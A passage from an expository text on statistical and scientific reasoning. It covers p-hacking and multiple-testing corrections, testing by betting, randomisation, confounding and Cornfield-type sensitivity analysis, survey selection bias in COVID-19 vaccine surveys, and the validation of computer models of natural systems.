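Fisher also calculated how repeating the test would affect the woman's results. If she takes the eight-cup test ten times and gets two perfect scores, the result is significant despite her mistakes in the other eight tests, because someone guessing would do that well less than 1% of the time. But if she gets only one perfect score and leaves out the nine failures, her report is misleading. Someone guessing has a 13% chance of at least one perfect score in ten attempts, compared with 1.4% in a single attempt. Fisher wrote that leaving out the failures would be illegitimate and would remove the basis of the calculation.

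Scientists who run many tests have the same problem. Ten independent tests of true null hypotheses at the 5% threshold give at least one false positive with probability

$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 0.40$$

and twenty tests do so with probability 0.64. In a well-known cartoon by Randall Munroe, scientists test twenty colours of jelly bean, find a significant link with acne for green ones only, and a newspaper reports that green jelly beans cause acne. Running several tests or analyses and reporting only the ones that worked is called p-hacking.

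Most statisticians say that p-hacking raises the rate of false positives. Rubin (2026), in *p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach*, argues that this depends on which claim the researcher makes. If twenty colours of harmless jelly beans are tested independently at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is about 64%. That is the error rate for a claim about the whole family of colours. The chance that the test of green jelly beans comes out positive is still 5%, regardless of the other nineteen results. Rubin compares this to testing twenty athletes for drugs, where the number of athletes tested doesn't affect the accuracy of any one athlete's test.

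Mayo takes the opposite view in a passage that Rubin quotes. A search like this often turns up an impressive result by chance, so it has "scarcely reassured us" that it avoided that mistake this time. *Preregistration does not improve the transparent evaluation of severity in Popper's philosophy* (2024) explains that Mayo treats severity as a property of the whole testing procedure, including the unreported parts.

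Each of them is right in some cases, as the thousand hypotheses help to show. If scientists test each hypothesis once and journals print only the 125 positive results, 64% of the printed results are still correct. Rubin has a point in this case, which is like that of the athletes. But if the scientists try up to ten independent analyses of *every* hypothesis and report it as confirmed as soon as one gives a positive result, they confirm nearly all of the 100 true hypotheses and about 361 of the 900 false ones, so only 22% of their reports are correct. In Pollanen's model, as the number of analyses grows without limit, this share falls to the original 10%, so a positive report provides no evidence that a hypothesis is true.

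Rubin gives an example of this second kind. A researcher compares two groups, gets a p-value of 0.061, removes an outlier, gets 0.032 and reports only the second result. Two independent tests would have a 9.8% chance of at least one false positive. These two share almost all their data, so the chance is lower, but still above 5%. Rubin says the researcher has tested two different statistical hypotheses, each with its own 5% error rate. This definition is consistent, but a reader who wants to know whether the groups differ needs to know how often researchers who work this way would report a difference that isn't there.

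Rubin concedes that hidden negative results can mislead people about a broader claim, such as "jelly beans cause acne". He wants critics to ask why the researchers tested only green jelly beans. He prefers this to preregistration, in which researchers publish their analysis plan beforehand, because a critic may also think of tests that nobody has run. But readers can guess that jelly beans come in other colours more easily than they can guess how many ways a researcher tried to handle outliers.

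If researchers disclose all their tests, they can correct for how many they ran. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so with ten tests the usual 0.05 becomes 0.005. The chance of any false positive is at most 5%, whether or not the tests are independent. For independent tests, the Šidák correction allows a slightly higher threshold of 0.0051. Geneticists who scan about a million gene variants for links with a disease use 0.05 divided by a million, or $5 \times 10^{-8}$. At the ordinary 5% threshold, they would get about 50,000 false positives.

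Such corrections also hide real effects. A study with 80% power at a threshold of 0.05 has only about 50% at 0.005, and needs about 70% more observations to get back to 80%. Researchers who can tolerate some false leads often use a milder method that Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published in 1995. It limits the expected share of false results among those reported, rather than the chance of reporting any false result at all. With ten tests, the smallest p-value is compared with 0.005, the second smallest with 0.010, the third with 0.015 and so on. The researcher finds the largest p-value that is below its limit and accepts that result and all those with smaller p-values. If the four smallest are 0.001, 0.008, 0.012 and 0.019 and the rest are large, this method accepts four results and Bonferroni's accepts only one.

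### Testing by betting

Researchers can also get extra chances at a significant result by testing repeatedly as the data come in. If they check for significance at ten evenly spaced points and stop when the p-value falls below 0.05, the chance of a false positive is about 19%. If they keep testing indefinitely, they are practically sure to get one eventually. The usual remedy is to fix the number of observations or the number of checks in advance, but scientists often want to collect more data when a result looks promising.

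Shafer proposes replacing the p-value with the winnings from an imaginary series of bets against a hypothesis. The critic of the hypothesis starts with one unit of money and never adds more. The critic places each bet before seeing its outcome, at odds that would be fair if the hypothesis were true. The factor by which the money has grown is the betting score, or e-value. A large score discredits the hypothesis.

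Suppose an experimenter tosses a coin before each cup of tea, and a critic who doubts that the woman is guessing bets half of their current money each time that she will be right. At even odds, a correct answer multiplies the money by 1.5 and a wrong one by 0.5. Eight correct answers in a row multiply the critic's starting money by $1.5^8 \approx 25.6$. Seven correct answers and one mistake multiply it by only about 8.5, but the critic can ask for more cups.

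The critic can keep betting because nobody can expect to make money from fair bets, whatever rule they use for stopping. So if she is guessing, the critic's expected money never exceeds the original unit. If the money reached 20 units more than one time in 20, those successes alone would bring the average above one unit, and losses couldn't offset this because the money can't fall below zero. A critic who declares that she is not guessing once the money reaches 20 units therefore has at most a 5% chance of making that declaration if she is guessing, however long the betting continues. The French mathematician Jean Ville proved the general result in 1939.

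If the taster is really right 75% of the time, the critic needs about two dozen cups on average. That is close to the 23 cups in the table, although a fixed test at the same error rate generally has more power for the same number of observations. The critic also has to bet sensibly, because a critic who stakes everything on each cup loses it all at the taster's first mistake. Shafer sets no universal threshold and says that how convincing we find a score also depends on the reputation of the players.

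Betting doesn't remove the problem of hidden tests. If twenty critics each bet one unit against a different hypothesis and only the one who turned it into 20 publishes, we have to count all the money staked, as in Shafer's answer to the lottery paradox. A critic can also win for the wrong reason, for example if the cups with milk poured first are always slightly cooler.

### Randomisation and unknown causes

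The figure of 1 in 70 assumes that a woman without the skill could pick the right cups only by luck. But as Fisher pointed out, the cups always differ in other ways. The china varies in thickness, the tea gets stronger while the experimenter pours, and the later cups are cooler. He called such uncontrolled causes "strictly innumerable" and said that no amount of care could make them all equal.

Fisher's solution was to choose at random which cups get the milk first. Suppose that, because of differences in china and temperature, the woman is certain to pick cups 1, 4, 6 and 7. The experimenter draws four of the eight cups by lot. There are 70 equally likely sets, so the chance of drawing those same four cups is 1 in 70. The chance is the same however strongly such differences affect her choice, and the experimenter doesn't need to know what they are.

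Random selection can't protect against differences that the experimenter introduces along with the treatment. Suppose a woman is asked to sort cups of tea by whether the milk was poured first, and someone puts sugar in every milk-first cup. If she notices only the sugar, she will sort the cups either all correctly or all wrongly, and has a 1 in 2 chance of a perfect score. In medical trials, doctors therefore try to keep patients and staff from knowing who received the drug, so that nobody gives the treated patients extra attention.

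The reasoning is otherwise the same in medicine. If a computer assigns patients to a drug or a placebo at random, no feature of the patients can influence which one they get. (When patients or doctors choose, a confounder such as age or wealth can influence both the treatment and the recovery.) People often go further and say that randomisation makes the two groups alike in every respect except the treatment.

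The British philosopher John Worrall attacked that stronger claim in 2002. In any one trial, chance may put more of the younger or healthier patients in one group. Patients can also differ in indefinitely many ways, so the groups very likely differ substantially in at least one of them. For example, if 100 independent variables each have a 5% chance of a large imbalance, the chance of at least one large imbalance is over 99%. In 2018, the economist Angus Deaton and Nancy Cartwright similarly wrote that randomisation makes the estimate right on average over many repetitions of a trial, but that the estimate from a single trial can be far from the truth.

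The statistician Stephen Senn replied in 2013 that a valid analysis doesn't need balanced groups. What matters is the combined effect of all the variables on the outcome, and the standard error already allows for that. Suppose a trial has 100 patients in each group, and that changes in blood pressure within a group have a standard deviation of 10 points. The standard error of the difference between the groups is then

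$$10 \times \sqrt{\frac{1}{100} + \frac{1}{100}} \approx 1.4 \text{ points}$$

The spread of 10 points might come from one unknown gene that adds 20 points in half the patients, or from 100 unknown variables that each add 2 points in half the patients. The second case has many more chances of an imbalance, but each one matters less and they partly cancel. The standard error is 1.4 points in both cases. The doctors don't need to know which is true, because they can measure the spread directly from the patients.

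Senn's reply answers the argument from the number of variables, but the result of a single trial is still uncertain, because about one 95% interval in 20 will miss the true effect. Senn agrees that researchers should adjust for an imbalance they can see, for instance if the treated patients are five years younger. Deaton and Cartwright also warn that the standard error can be unreliable when a few people have extreme outcomes. If one patient in a thousand runs up an enormous hospital bill, most small trials of medical costs will include no such patient, and their margins of error will be far too narrow.

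### Carrying a result to other people

A standard error measures uncertainty about the average effect only for the people in the trial, or for the population from which the researchers drew them at random. Suppose a drug lowers blood pressure by 12 points in people who carry a certain gene and has no effect on anyone else. In a trial where half the patients are carriers, the average effect is 6 points. In a country where one person in ten is a carrier, it is 1.2 points. Adding more patients from the trial's population wouldn't correct the estimate for the country. The average also doesn't show that the drug doesn't work for half of the patients in the trial.

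To apply a trial's result in another country, doctors need to know what the effect depends on and how common that is there. Deaton and Cartwright stress that this knowledge has to come from outside the trial. A new trial in the other country would also settle the question, but only for that country.

Schools have the same difficulty. In the 1980s Tennessee randomly assigned thousands of young children to small or ordinary classes, and the children in small classes learned more. Partly because of that result, California began reducing class sizes statewide in 1996, but evaluators couldn't show that this had clearly raised achievement. The Tennessee experiment needed a limited number of extra teachers and rooms, but California needed them in almost every district at once. Many schools there hired teachers without full qualifications and turned libraries and music rooms into classrooms.

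## Observational studies and unmeasured variables

Tennessee could randomly assign children to small classes, but nobody can force a thousand teenagers to smoke thirty cigarettes a day and forbid another thousand to smoke. Fisher (1958) described that experiment in *Cigarettes, Cancer, and Statistics* to explain why it would never happen. Researchers therefore have to use observational studies, which compare people who chose to smoke with people who chose not to.

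Fisher illustrated the difficulty with a correlation that the statistician Udny Yule had noticed. In years when Britain imported many apples, it also had many divorces. When A and B are correlated, A may cause B, B may cause A, or something else may cause both. Random assignment of A rules out the second and third explanations, but an observational study leaves them open.

### How a confounder creates an association

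Suppose researchers follow 1,000 coffee drinkers and 1,000 people who don't drink coffee, and count the cases of heart disease. Suppose also that coffee has no effect on the heart, but smoking raises the risk of heart disease from 2% to 10% and makes people drink more coffee.

| | Coffee drinkers | Cases among them | Other people | Cases among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smokers | 600 | 60 (10%) | 200 | 20 (10%) |
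| Non-smokers | 400 | 8 (2%) | 800 | 16 (2%) |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 68 (6.8%) | 1,000 | 36 (3.6%) |

Coffee drinkers get heart disease 1.9 times as often as other people. But among smokers, the risk is the same whether or not they drink coffee, and the same is true among non-smokers. The association comes entirely from smoking, the confounder. Following more people would narrow the margin of error but leave the ratio at about 1.9.

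A confounder can even reverse an association. In the Yule–Simpson paradox, two variables are positively associated in a whole population but negatively associated within every group (Ding and VanderWeele, 2014, *Generalized Cornfield conditions for the risk difference*).

Researchers who recorded smoking can avoid the error by comparing smokers with smokers and non-smokers with non-smokers, but they can't do this with a variable they never measured. Zhang and Small (2026), in *A simple sensitivity analysis for observational studies*, give a real example about caffeine. In 1987 Martin and Bracken reported that pregnant women who consumed 150 to 300 mg a day were 2.3 times as likely to have a baby of low birth weight as women who consumed none (95% interval 1.1 to 5.2). They had adjusted for smoking, alcohol, marijuana and several other variables, but not for others, such as cocaine. Bech and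 colleagues later ran a trial that randomly assigned some pregnant women who drank at least three cups of coffee a day to switch to decaffeinated coffee. The switch had no effect on low birth weight.

### Fisher's gene and Cornfield's answer

Around 1950, Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill questioned about 1,500 lung cancer patients in British hospitals and a similar number of other patients. Cigarette smokers, especially heavy ones, were more common among the lung cancer patients. By 1958 Fisher had read that nineteen investigations around the world had found the same association, but he called them "mere repetitions of evidence of the same kind". If a confounder had produced the association in Doll and Hill's study, it could have produced it in the others too.

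Fisher thought the most likely confounder was genetic. Inbred strains of mice differ in how often they get cancer, and he guessed that smokers differ genetically from nonsmokers, so the same genes might cause both the smoking and the cancer. He also thought early lung cancer might cause a slight irritation that people soothe by smoking. He pointed to an awkward result in Doll and Hill's own data, where the cancer patients were less likely than the controls to say they inhaled. He didn't claim to have proved any explanation, and he asked for research on inhaling and on smokers' genes.

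The American statistician Jerome Cornfield and five colleagues answered Fisher in 1959, in a review reprinted as *Smoking and lung cancer* (Cornfield, Haenszel and colleagues, 2009). They calculated how strongly any hidden factor would have to be linked to smoking to explain the cancers, which they could do without identifying Fisher's gene.

Suppose that smoking is harmless, and that a share $p_1$ of smokers and a smaller share $p_0$ of non-smokers have the hidden factor. People with the factor have a lung cancer risk of $r_1$, and people without it have a lower risk, $r_0$. Everybody then has at least the risk $r_0$, and those with the factor have an extra $r_1 - r_0$. The ratio of the smokers' risk to the non-smokers' risk is

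$$RR = \frac{r_0 + p_1(r_1 - r_0)}{r_0 + p_0(r_1 - r_0)}$$

If $r_0$ were zero, this would equal $p_1/p_0$. Adding the same positive amount to the top and bottom of a fraction greater than 1 brings it closer to 1, so in general

$$RR \le \frac{p_1}{p_0}$$

Smokers had about nine times the lung cancer risk of non-smokers. For a hidden factor to explain all of this difference, it would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers, so at most 11% of non-smokers could have it. It would also have to multiply the risk of cancer by at least nine, because smokers' average risk can't be higher than the risk with the factor, and non-smokers' average risk can't be lower than the risk without it. *Cornfield on cigarette smoking and lung cancer and how to assess causality* (Zwahlen, 2009) gives a ratio of about 60 for heavy smokers, so the factor would have to be at least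 60 times as common among them as among non-smokers.

The inequality is a theorem, but it doesn't prove that no such factor exists. To argue that none did, Cornfield and colleagues relied on a judgement about biology, writing that "no such agent has been found or suggested" (quoted in *Semiparametric sensitivity analysis*, 2021).

Cornfield and colleagues also answered Joseph Berkson, a critic of the smoking studies, who had suggested that the way people entered the studies might have biased the results. They replied that the difference in death rates between smokers and non-smokers should then have faded as the studies went on, but it grew.

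*Causation, mediation and explanation* argues that the rapid rise of lung cancer had already refuted Fisher, presumably because a population's genes can't change that fast. Fisher attributed part of the rise to X-rays and better diagnosis. He also objected that lung cancer was increasing faster in men, although smoking had increased more among women. But lung cancer usually develops decades after people start to smoke, and women's rates later rose steeply.

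Geneticists have since found a factor of the kind Fisher proposed. Variants on chromosome 15 influence how much people smoke and directly affect the risk of lung cancer. But Zhang and Small report that, among people who smoke the same amount, two copies of the risk variant multiply the odds of lung cancer by about 1.7. Even if every smoker had two copies and every non-smoker had none, this difference alone would make smokers' odds of lung cancer only about 1.7 times those of non-smokers.

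### The E-value

Cornfield's condition makes a hidden factor look more powerful than it is, because it considers the factor's links to smoking and to cancer separately. Ding and VanderWeele (2015), in *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions*, combine them. Let $a$ be how many times as common the factor is among exposed people (here, smokers), and $b$ how many times it multiplies the risk. The largest ratio it can produce by itself is

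$$\frac{ab}{a+b-1}$$

In the coffee example, smoking is three times as common among coffee drinkers and multiplies the risk by five, so it can produce a ratio of at most 15/7, or about 2.1. The actual ratio was 1.9. A factor that barely met both of Cornfield's requirements, with $a$ and $b$ equal to nine, could produce a ratio of at most 4.8, not nine. With suitable definitions of $a$ and $b$, the formula also covers several hidden confounders acting together.

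Setting $a$ and $b$ equal and solving for the value that just explains the observed ratio gives the E-value:

$$E = RR + \sqrt{RR\,(RR-1)}$$

This E-value is unrelated to the e-value in Shafer's betting tests. For a ratio of nine, it is about 17.5. For Martin and Bracken's ratio of 2.3 it is 4.0, but for the lower end of their interval, 1.1, it is only 1.4, so adjusting for a weak confounder could have made the result compatible with no effect.

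The E-value depends only on the ratio, so a ratio of 2 gives 3.4 whether the researchers adjusted for twenty confounders or none. A badly designed comparison can produce a large ratio, and therefore a large E-value. In 1976 Ewan Cameron and Linus Pauling reported that 100 terminal cancer patients who took vitamin C lived about 210 days on average, compared with about 50 days for 1,000 similar patients who didn't. William DeWys of the National Cancer Institute found evidence that doctors had declared the treated patients terminally ill much earlier in their disease than the untreated patients. Randomised trials later found no effect on survival.

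A smaller association can deserve more trust if the exposure was nearly random. Zhang and Small cite a study of people who had lost a spouse or child in a car crash four to seven years earlier. The researchers included only crashes for which the driver was not responsible, and found that 31% of the bereaved often couldn't shake off low spirits, compared with 10% of similar people. The lower end of the interval for the difference is 6 percentage points, but even that is hard to explain by a confounder, because being hit by somebody else's car is largely bad luck.

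*Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values* recommends that researchers name the confounders they are worried about and compare the E-value with the strength of known confounders. *A Bayesian Reinterpretation of Cornfield-Type Sensitivity Analysis* (2026) criticizes such thresholds for describing how strong a confounder would have to be to explain away a result, but not how probable such a confounder is. Its Bayesian alternative gives that probability, but researchers must first supply a prior for something they haven't measured.

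Worst-case calculations can also be too pessimistic. *Stochastic Sensitivity Analysis for Matched Observational Studies* (2026) considers 122 pairs of a smoker and a similar non-smoker in which exactly one person died of lung cancer. The smoker died in 110 of them. The usual worst-case method assumes that in every pair, the person who died had the hidden gene and the other person did not. The real variant is far from a perfect predictor, since a single copy raises the odds of lung cancer by only about 30%.

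### Hormone therapy and heart disease

In the 1980s and 1990s, observational studies persuaded many doctors that hormone therapy after the menopause protected women's hearts. *Randomized Trials Built on Sand* gives the pooled results from 1998. Compared with women who took no hormones, women who took oestrogen alone had 0.70 times the risk of coronary heart disease (95% interval 0.65 to 0.75), and women who took oestrogen with progestin had 0.66 times the risk (0.53 to 0.84).

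The Women's Health Initiative, a large American trial, then randomly assigned more than 16,000 women to oestrogen with progestin or to a placebo. The organisers stopped this part of the trial in 2002, after an average of 5.2 years, because the harms outweighed the benefits. The women on hormones had developed coronary heart disease at 1.29 times the rate of the women on placebo (1.02 to 1.63). A separate trial of oestrogen alone ran until 2004 and found no significant increase, according to *Menopausal Hormone Therapy and Cardiovascular Risk*.

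Confounding was an obvious possible explanation, since women who chose hormones may have been healthier or better off to begin with. *Assessing observational studies of medical treatments* mentions one observational study that came close to the trials' results after adjusting for socioeconomic status.

Another error in the observational studies came from enrolling women who were already taking hormones, many of them for years. The trials showed that the extra risk came early in treatment, and *Incident Exposures, Prevalent Exposures, and Causal Inference* explains that most of the women in the observational studies had already passed through that period before they enrolled.

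An invented example shows how large this error can be. Suppose 10,000 women start hormones and 10,000 similar women don't. In each group, 100 women have such diseased arteries that they will have a heart attack within five years. Without hormones, 20 of these women have their heart attack each year. Hormones bring many of the attacks forward, so 60 happen in the first year and 10 in each of the next four. Researchers who start counting in the second year find 40 attacks among hormone users and 80 among the others. They conclude that hormones halve the risk, although hormones prevented no attacks over the five years and tripled the number in the first year.

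The Women's Health Initiative also followed women who chose for themselves whether to take hormones. When researchers grouped these women by how long they had been taking hormones at enrolment, the results for heart disease were consistent with the trial's. Miguel Hernán and colleagues took a similar approach in 2008 with the Nurses' Health Study, a long-running American observational study. They reanalysed it as if it were a trial, counting follow-up from when women started treatment. An E-value would not have revealed the timing problem, because it measures only how strong a confounder would have to be to explain away the association. For the pooled ratio of 0.70, the E-value is 2.2 (researchers first invert ratios below 1).

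Trials and observational studies still partly disagree. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of effects of menopausal hormone therapy* covers 26 trials and 47 observational studies published from 2000 to 2019. Both kinds of study found more blood clots in the veins among hormone users, but the observational studies still found fewer heart attacks (0.79 times the risk). Women in the trials were older and had more underlying disease, so both results could be right if hormones are safer soon after the menopause. Researchers formed this "timing hypothesis" partly by comparing subgroups after the trial had ended, so the evidence for it is weaker than if they had predicted the difference in advance.

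### How often observational studies agree with trials

Hormone therapy is a famous case because the results clashed, so it can't show how often such clashes happen. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials*, collected 106 pairs, each with a randomised trial and an observational analysis designed to imitate it. In this kind of analysis, called a target trial emulation, researchers write down the trial's rules for who may take part, which treatments to compare and when follow-up starts, then apply those rules to existing records, such as insurance claims.

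On average, the two methods gave almost the same result. The ratio of the observational estimate to the trial's was 0.97 (95% interval 0.92 to 1.03). But errors in opposite directions can cancel in an average, and individual pairs often disagreed. The correlation between the estimates was only 0.58, although it rose to 0.83 in the 62 pairs where the emulation closely matched the trial's design. Chance alone should produce a statistically significant difference in 5% of pairs, but there was one in 21% of all pairs. That is not much worse than Bailey's figure of 18% for trials themselves.

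The comparison may make observational studies look more reliable than they are, however. All the researchers knew the trial's result before they did their emulation, and only 17 of the 49 studies had registered a public protocol. Lars Hemkens and colleagues examined 16 observational studies of routine health data that were published before the corresponding trials, and found that the studies had overestimated the treatments' effect on deaths by about 31%. Those studies were not designed as emulations, so part of the difference may come from their methods rather than from what the researchers knew.

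Nutrition studies show a similar pattern. *Evaluating agreement between individual nutrition randomised controlled trials and cohort studies* matched 54 trials with observational studies and found that the ratio between their results averaged 1.00, but the expected range for a new pair was 0.64 to 1.56. A reader with only an observational result therefore can't assume that a trial of the same question would closely agree.

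### Large surveys and biased selection

A survey can go wrong in a similar way when a variable influences both people's answers and whether they take part. This error can rarely be measured, but *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) measures it by comparing three surveys, which asked American adults whether they had received a COVID-19 vaccine, against the doses counted by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).

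| Survey | Average responses | How the organisers recruited people | Overestimate in mid-May 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi-Facebook | 250,000 a week | Invitations to active Facebook users | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 per wave | Texts and emails to randomly chosen households with a known phone number or email address | 14 points |
| Axios-Ipsos | 1,000 per wave | Letters to randomly chosen addresses, with tablets and internet access for people who had none | 4 points |

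With 250,000 answers, the usual 95% margin of error is about 0.2 percentage points, so the error in the Delphi-Facebook estimate was more than 70 times that margin. The much wider Axios-Ipsos intervals contained the CDC figure in 10 of 11 waves.

Bradley and colleagues explain the errors with an equation that one of them, the statistician Xiao-Li Meng, had published earlier. If $n$ people out of a population of $N$ answer, then

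$$\text{error} = \rho \times \sqrt{\frac{N-n}{n}} \times \sigma$$

The last factor, $\sigma$, is the standard deviation of the true answers in the population. It is zero if everyone would give the same answer, and for a yes-or-no question it is largest, at 0.5, when the population is evenly split. The middle factor measures the quantity of data and reaches zero when everybody answers. The first, $\rho$, measures the quality of the data. It is the correlation, across the whole population, between a person's answer and whether the survey recorded it. (False or misunderstood answers also affect $\rho$, which is then no longer strictly a correlation.)

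For Delphi-Facebook, $N$ was about 255 million and $n$ about 250,000, so the middle factor was about 32. With $\sigma$ near 0.5, an error of 0.17 requires a correlation of only about 0.01. A difference in response rates that is small in absolute terms can produce this correlation. If half of all adults are vaccinated, and 13 in 10,000 vaccinated people answer but only 6.5 in 10,000 of the others do, then two thirds of the answers come from vaccinated people, and the estimate is 67% instead of 50%.

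In a simple random sample, $\rho$ is typically about $1/\sqrt{N}$, here about 0.00006. The population size then nearly cancels out of the equation, leaving the standard error, $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. That is why a random sample of 1,000 works about as well for a large country as for a small one. When people decide for themselves whether to answer, $\rho$ doesn't shrink as the population grows, so the error depends on the share of the population that answers.

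Bradley and colleagues also calculated the effective sample size, which is the size of a simple random sample with the same expected error. With $\sigma$ at 0.5, the standard error equals 0.17 when $n$ is about 9. By their calculation, Delphi-Facebook's roughly 250,000 weekly responses had an effective sample size of less than 10 in April 2021. Inviting more Facebook users would have left the estimate near 67% as long as vaccinated people remained twice as likely to answer.

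Survey organisers try to correct such errors by giving more weight to under-represented groups, much as a study might compare smokers only with other smokers. Delphi-Facebook's weights didn't include education or race, and people without a college degree, who were less likely to be vaccinated, remained under-represented by nearly 20 points. But the Household Pulse weighted for both, and its estimate of vaccination was still 14 points too high. Political allegiance and rural residence may explain part of the remaining error, but neither survey adjusted for them.

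The CDC's count may also have been wrong, so Bradley and colleagues repeated their analysis assuming it was off by 5% or 10%. The two big surveys still did badly. Smaller surveys are not always more accurate, and two of the three other small or medium-sized surveys they checked also missed the CDC figure.

Researchers can seldom check a survey against a count like the CDC's. The same surveys also asked people whether they were willing to be vaccinated, which no agency could count. In late March 2021, Delphi-Facebook's state estimates of willingness were on average 8.5 points lower than the Household Pulse's, far more than sampling error could explain. Nobody could tell from the answers which survey was more accurate.

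## Computer models of natural systems

Scientists cannot use a survey or experiment to find out where buried nuclear waste will be in 10,000 years. When the US government considered storing waste at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, scientists therefore used computer models of the groundwater. These models divide the rock into blocks. The modellers enter properties such as how easily water passes through each block, and the computer uses the equations of fluid flow to calculate how water moves between blocks, one time step at a time. Climate models treat the air and the oceans in much the same way.

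The law may require regulators to establish that computer models of natural systems are trustworthy, and by the 1990s many modellers were describing theirs as "verified" or "validated". Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) argued in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* that nobody can verify or validate a model of a natural system.

### The argument of 1994

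Oreskes and colleagues argue that people can verify a model, meaning show that it is true, only in a closed system. Suppose an author tells a friend that if it rains tomorrow, she will stay at home and revise a paper. It rains, but the author is out when the friend visits. The friend decides that her statement was false, but later learns that she left because her mother had died. She had meant what she said, but her statement was incomplete because it left out everything that might keep her from staying at home, and nobody could have listed all of that in advance.

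Some parts of a model are closed. Programmers can prove that a piece of code follows its specification, or compare its output with an exact solution to the equations. But exact solutions exist only for simple cases, and people build computer models for the cases that don't have them.

The model as a whole is open, partly because nobody fully knows its inputs. Hydrologists measure how easily water passes through small samples of rock, but a block in the model may be tens of metres or kilometres across, and its value may not be a simple average of the sample values. To measure every block completely, they would have to dig up the site. The measurements also depend on auxiliary hypotheses. For example, geochemists often assume that the minerals in a rock have reached equilibrium with the water around them, although many rocks contain evidence to the contrary.

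If a model's output disagrees with observations, modellers may be unable to tell which assumption is at fault (Duhem's problem). Oreskes and colleagues think that modellers are in an even worse position when the output agrees. Suppose a scientist tells a friend that she will stay home and work on her paper if it rains. The friend finds her at home with the paper and concludes that it must be raining. But the sun may be shining, and she may have decided that the paper was more important than the weather. Logicians call this mistake affirming the consequent. A modeller makes the same mistake by arguing that a model must be true because its predictions came true.

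Other models may fit the data equally well, which scientists call nonuniqueness. Suppose rain soaks into a strip of land between two parallel rivers and flows underground towards them. In a simple model, the groundwater halfway between the rivers stands above river level by

$$h = \frac{R L^2}{2T}$$

where $R$ is the depth of water that soaks in each year, $L$ is the distance to either river, and $T$, the transmissivity, measures how easily water flows through the ground. If $L$ is 1,000 metres, $R$ is 0.2 metres a year and $T$ is 10,000 square metres a year, then $h$ is 10 metres. Doubling both $R$ and $T$ gives 10 metres as well, so water-level readings can't distinguish the two models, however many there are. But the water moves twice as fast in the second model. If pollution takes 40 years to reach the river in the first, it takes 20 in the second. To choose between them, hydrologists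 need another kind of measurement, such as how much groundwater enters the rivers.

Errors can also cancel. If the second pair of values is right, a modeller who uses the first pair has made two large errors, but the model still matches every water level.

### Calibration

Hydrologists usually know the water levels better than the properties of the ground, so they calibrate a model by adjusting those properties until its output matches the levels. Some calibrate with one part of the data, compare the model's output with the rest, and call the model verified if the two match well. Oreskes and colleagues object that the match is usually poor and that modellers then adjust the model again, so the second step is only more calibration.

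The philosopher Bas van Fraassen argued that science aims for empirical adequacy, meaning fit with the observations, rather than truth. Oreskes and colleagues say that a calibrated model has only "forced empirical adequacy", because modellers have to refit it whenever more data arrive. Even a model that fits all the past data may fail later. An input error too small to notice over 20 years may become large over 10,000, and the natural system may change.

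Oreskes and colleagues conclude that models are still useful for exploring "what if" questions and for finding out which measurements modellers most need. Successful predictions, especially varied ones, also make a model more probable. Oreskes and colleagues call this confirmation and say that it is always partial.

The logic is sound, but it applies to every general claim in science, as Oreskes and colleagues accept. Astronomers can't verify their model of the solar system in this sense either, yet they predict eclipses very accurately. So the argument rules out proof, but it doesn't show whether a particular model is reliable enough to use.

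### Fitness for a purpose

In *Testing ecological models*, the ecologist Edward Rykiel (1996) defines validation as showing that a model is acceptable for its intended use, rather than proving it true. The modellers first state the purpose, the conditions of use and the performance they require, and then test the model. If the conditions change, they have to test it again. A forest model could pass such a test for predicting timber yields even if its account of how trees grow was wrong. Rykiel complains that many ecologists claim to have validated a model without stating any criteria.

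Parker (2020), in *Model Evaluation*, goes further and questions the word "confirmation" too. Scientists usually know from the start that a model is false, because they have simplified it, so it makes little sense to gather evidence that it is true. Bokulich and Oreskes (2017), in *Models in the Geosciences*, mention a physical example, a working model of San Francisco Bay that the US Army Corps of Engineers built at a scale of 1:1,000 horizontally and 1:100 vertically, which makes it ten times too deep for its width. At a uniform scale of 1:1,000, a channel 10 metres deep would be only a centimetre deep in the model, and the water wouldn't flow as it does in the bay.

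Parker proposes testing whether a model is adequate for a purpose, meaning that particular users, using it in a particular way and in particular circumstances, are very likely to achieve that purpose. For example, forecasters may want to predict whether a hurricane will raise the sea above a dangerous level at certain places within 48 hours. They can test a model for this purpose directly, by checking its predictions for a sample of storms. Scientists can test a model of how radioactive material would spread from a local reactor only indirectly, for instance on other materials released elsewhere, because a direct test would require a nuclear accident. If the reactor stands among hills, a successful test over flat land would be weak evidence that the model is adequate.

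On this view, forecasters who only want a correct prediction can use a model whose errors reliably cancel. But it is hard to know whether the errors will still cancel in new conditions.

People also have to know a model's purpose to judge whether the model is adequate for it. Wallis (2026), in *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, argues that this knowledge can be missing for processed data, because the people who produce the data may not be the people who use them. Wallis's example is research on microbiomes, the communities of microbes that live in places such as the human gut.

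In *Models, validation, and applied geochemistry*, the geochemist Kirk Nordstrom (2012) defends the strict position. Nordstrom asks readers to imagine that scientists have "provisionally accepted" one model and "validated" another. Most people would feel safer with the second, so a technical definition that makes the two phrases equivalent will mislead them. Nordstrom also distrusts the incentives, because a consultant with a large contract to validate a model is unlikely to report that validation is impossible.

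Nordstrom denies that the dispute is merely semantic, but much of it is about words. All these writers accept that a match with data doesn't prove a model true, and that a model may work for one use and fail for another. Nordstrom describes a calculation which showed that groundwater in a Pennsylvania limestone had reached equilibrium with the mineral calcite. He says that the model worked well enough for that aquifer and objects only to calling the result validation, which is what Rykiel would call it. Rykiel replies to Oreskes and colleagues that dictionaries treat "confirm" and "validate" as synonyms, so switching words gains nothing. Nordstrom's point about public misunderstanding is a factual claim that a survey could test. (The US Environmental Protection Agency has avoided the problem by using "model evaluation" instead.)

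The more serious disagreement is over predictions that nobody can check in time. Nordstrom says that modelling how a waste store will behave over 10,000 years is not scientific, because no one can test the result before deciding whether to build it. Scientists who worked on Yucca Mountain answered that they could test the parts of the model separately. Nordstrom replies that they can do so only over short periods, and that the parts may affect one another in ways that separate tests don't reveal. Such a model doesn't meet Rykiel's definition either, since nobody has data from the conditions in which people would rely on it.

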